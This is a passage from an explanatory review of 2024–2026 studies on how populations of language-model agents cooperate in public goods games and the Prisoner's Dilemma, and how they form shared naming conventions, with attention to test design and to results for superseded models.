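Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied a public goods game with five players and 20 rounds. When each model played with copies of itself and could not communicate, Qwen Plus never contributed and Grok 3 contributed in 16% of decisions. The researchers then formed six mixed groups, leaving out one of their six models each time. Players in these groups could talk, and they elected a manager who could punish and reward them. All six groups cooperated at least 99% of the time.

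The mixed groups also had communication and a manager, so this result does not show that cooperative partners made Qwen more cooperative. Communication alone raised cooperation among copies of Qwen from 0% to 62%. The threshold for cooperation is also low, since a player who gives 1 of 20 tokens counts as cooperating.

Removing the manager shows the other players' influence more clearly. Cooperation fell by only half a percentage point in the group without Qwen and by 9 to 19.5 points in the other five. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can keep cooperating with one defector but not with two. Their best evidence is a group of four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and one Qwen, which cooperated 99.5% of the time. But one of the five groups with larger drops included Qwen and not Grok, so it had only one of the two models that mostly defected on their own. The choice of the other four players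 seems to matter too, and a fair test would vary the number of defectors while keeping the rest of the group the same.

### Human averages without human variety

If language models behaved enough like people, they could stand in for them in such tests, as imitation programs do in Hanabi. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment in which players on a network play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. They tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation rate was closest to that of people. Because they selected the model for this similarity, the similarity is only weak evidence that it behaves like people.

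On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29% and varied less, with a standard deviation of 7 points. They also responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but did not remove this difference.

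An agent tested with such stand-ins for people would rarely meet the very generous or very selfish partners it would meet among real people. Its average score might be about right even if it would fail badly with those partners.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Cooperation is harder to interpret when agents also have to agree on one of several equally good options. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each pick one of ten letters as a name. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and the prompt does not mention a population. All four models tested still settled on a single name for the whole group.

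The names were equally useful, but populations settled on some much more often than others. With only two names to choose from, agents with no memories picked each about equally often, yet their populations still favoured one. The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. After two particular failed meetings, an agent chose the name M 85% of the time, but when M and Q were swapped in those meetings, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent at a time, before it has any history, would miss this bias.

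*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which the bias grew stronger in larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. Cross-play between separate runs of one model would then reveal no incompatible conventions, just as it missed them among the self-play agents that all went to the western landmark. A population running on a different model might choose the other word, so the test should pair populations from different models.

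The follow-up replaced live models with simulated agents that chose words using probabilities measured once from each model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses such measurements to simulate populations for up to 100,000 rounds. This makes large experiments practical, but a new model or prompt would require new measurements.

Showing every agent the same list of names in the same order can produce false agreement. Bin Tareaf found that, with five models, agents matched from the first meeting by always choosing the first name on the list. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, groups using these models needed 75 to 129 meetings to establish a convention instead of 50, the fewest the test could detect. Each group still settled on one name, so the agents shared a preference for the name itself and not just for its position.

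To test whether a convention lasts, researchers can add a committed minority, a group of agents that always use a name other than the established one. This resembles resident mode with visitors that never adapt. In experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, a large enough minority made everyone else switch, while a smaller one left the population divided. Overturning a name that the model favoured took a larger minority than overturning the alternative, so a threshold measured in only one direction is incomplete.

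In human experiments, the minority needed to overturn a convention was between 21% and 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold for seven models. Two switched when the minority reached 20%, and the other five needed at least 30%. Two more models kept their convention even with a minority of 40%. Resistance to change protects a population from a few manipulators, but it also makes a bad convention harder to replace.

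### Training against varied partners

The tests so far use the agents without further training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reports cooperation from agents trained against varied opponents, but these were small recurrent networks, not language models, and they played only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2026, VentureBeat wrongly reported that the researchers, who were at Google, had trained "an LLM agent".

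Each learning agent played half its 100-round games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it faced. In this setup, agents came to cooperate when trained with either of the two learning algorithms that the researchers tried.

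Learners ended in mutual defection if they never met fixed strategies, or if they met them but knew from the start of each game who the opponent was. To learn to cooperate, agents therefore needed varied opponents and also had to work out whom they were playing from the opponent's moves.

A further experiment tested each stage of the paper's explanation that mutual extortion leads to cooperation. The researchers trained an agent only against fixed strategies, then froze it. A new agent trained against this frozen agent learned to extort it. The researchers then trained two extorting agents against each other. With the researchers' own algorithm, the two learned to cooperate. With A2C, a more standard algorithm, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into defection. The step from mutual extortion to cooperation is therefore less reliable than the main result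 suggests.

Alexander Meulemans, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect in language models by using standard training methods and partners with different prompts or models. The paper's experiments did not test this claim. A language model may also recognize the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training text, which a small network trained from scratch cannot do. Before relying on the method, developers would need to train language models this way and test agents from separate runs together, in both familiar games and games with altered payoffs.

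### Results for models that users have replaced

Five of the six agents in *CoopEval* ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have superseded. Most of the models in the study with elected managers are even older. Huynh and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but those two also have successors. *OpenSocialJax* tested a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, in its river and orchard games.

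Test results may not carry over even to a newer model from the same company. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while its similarly sized successor, Qwen2.5-7B, cooperated in 100%. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests with each new release. They should also test groups that mix the old and new versions, since users rarely all switch at once.
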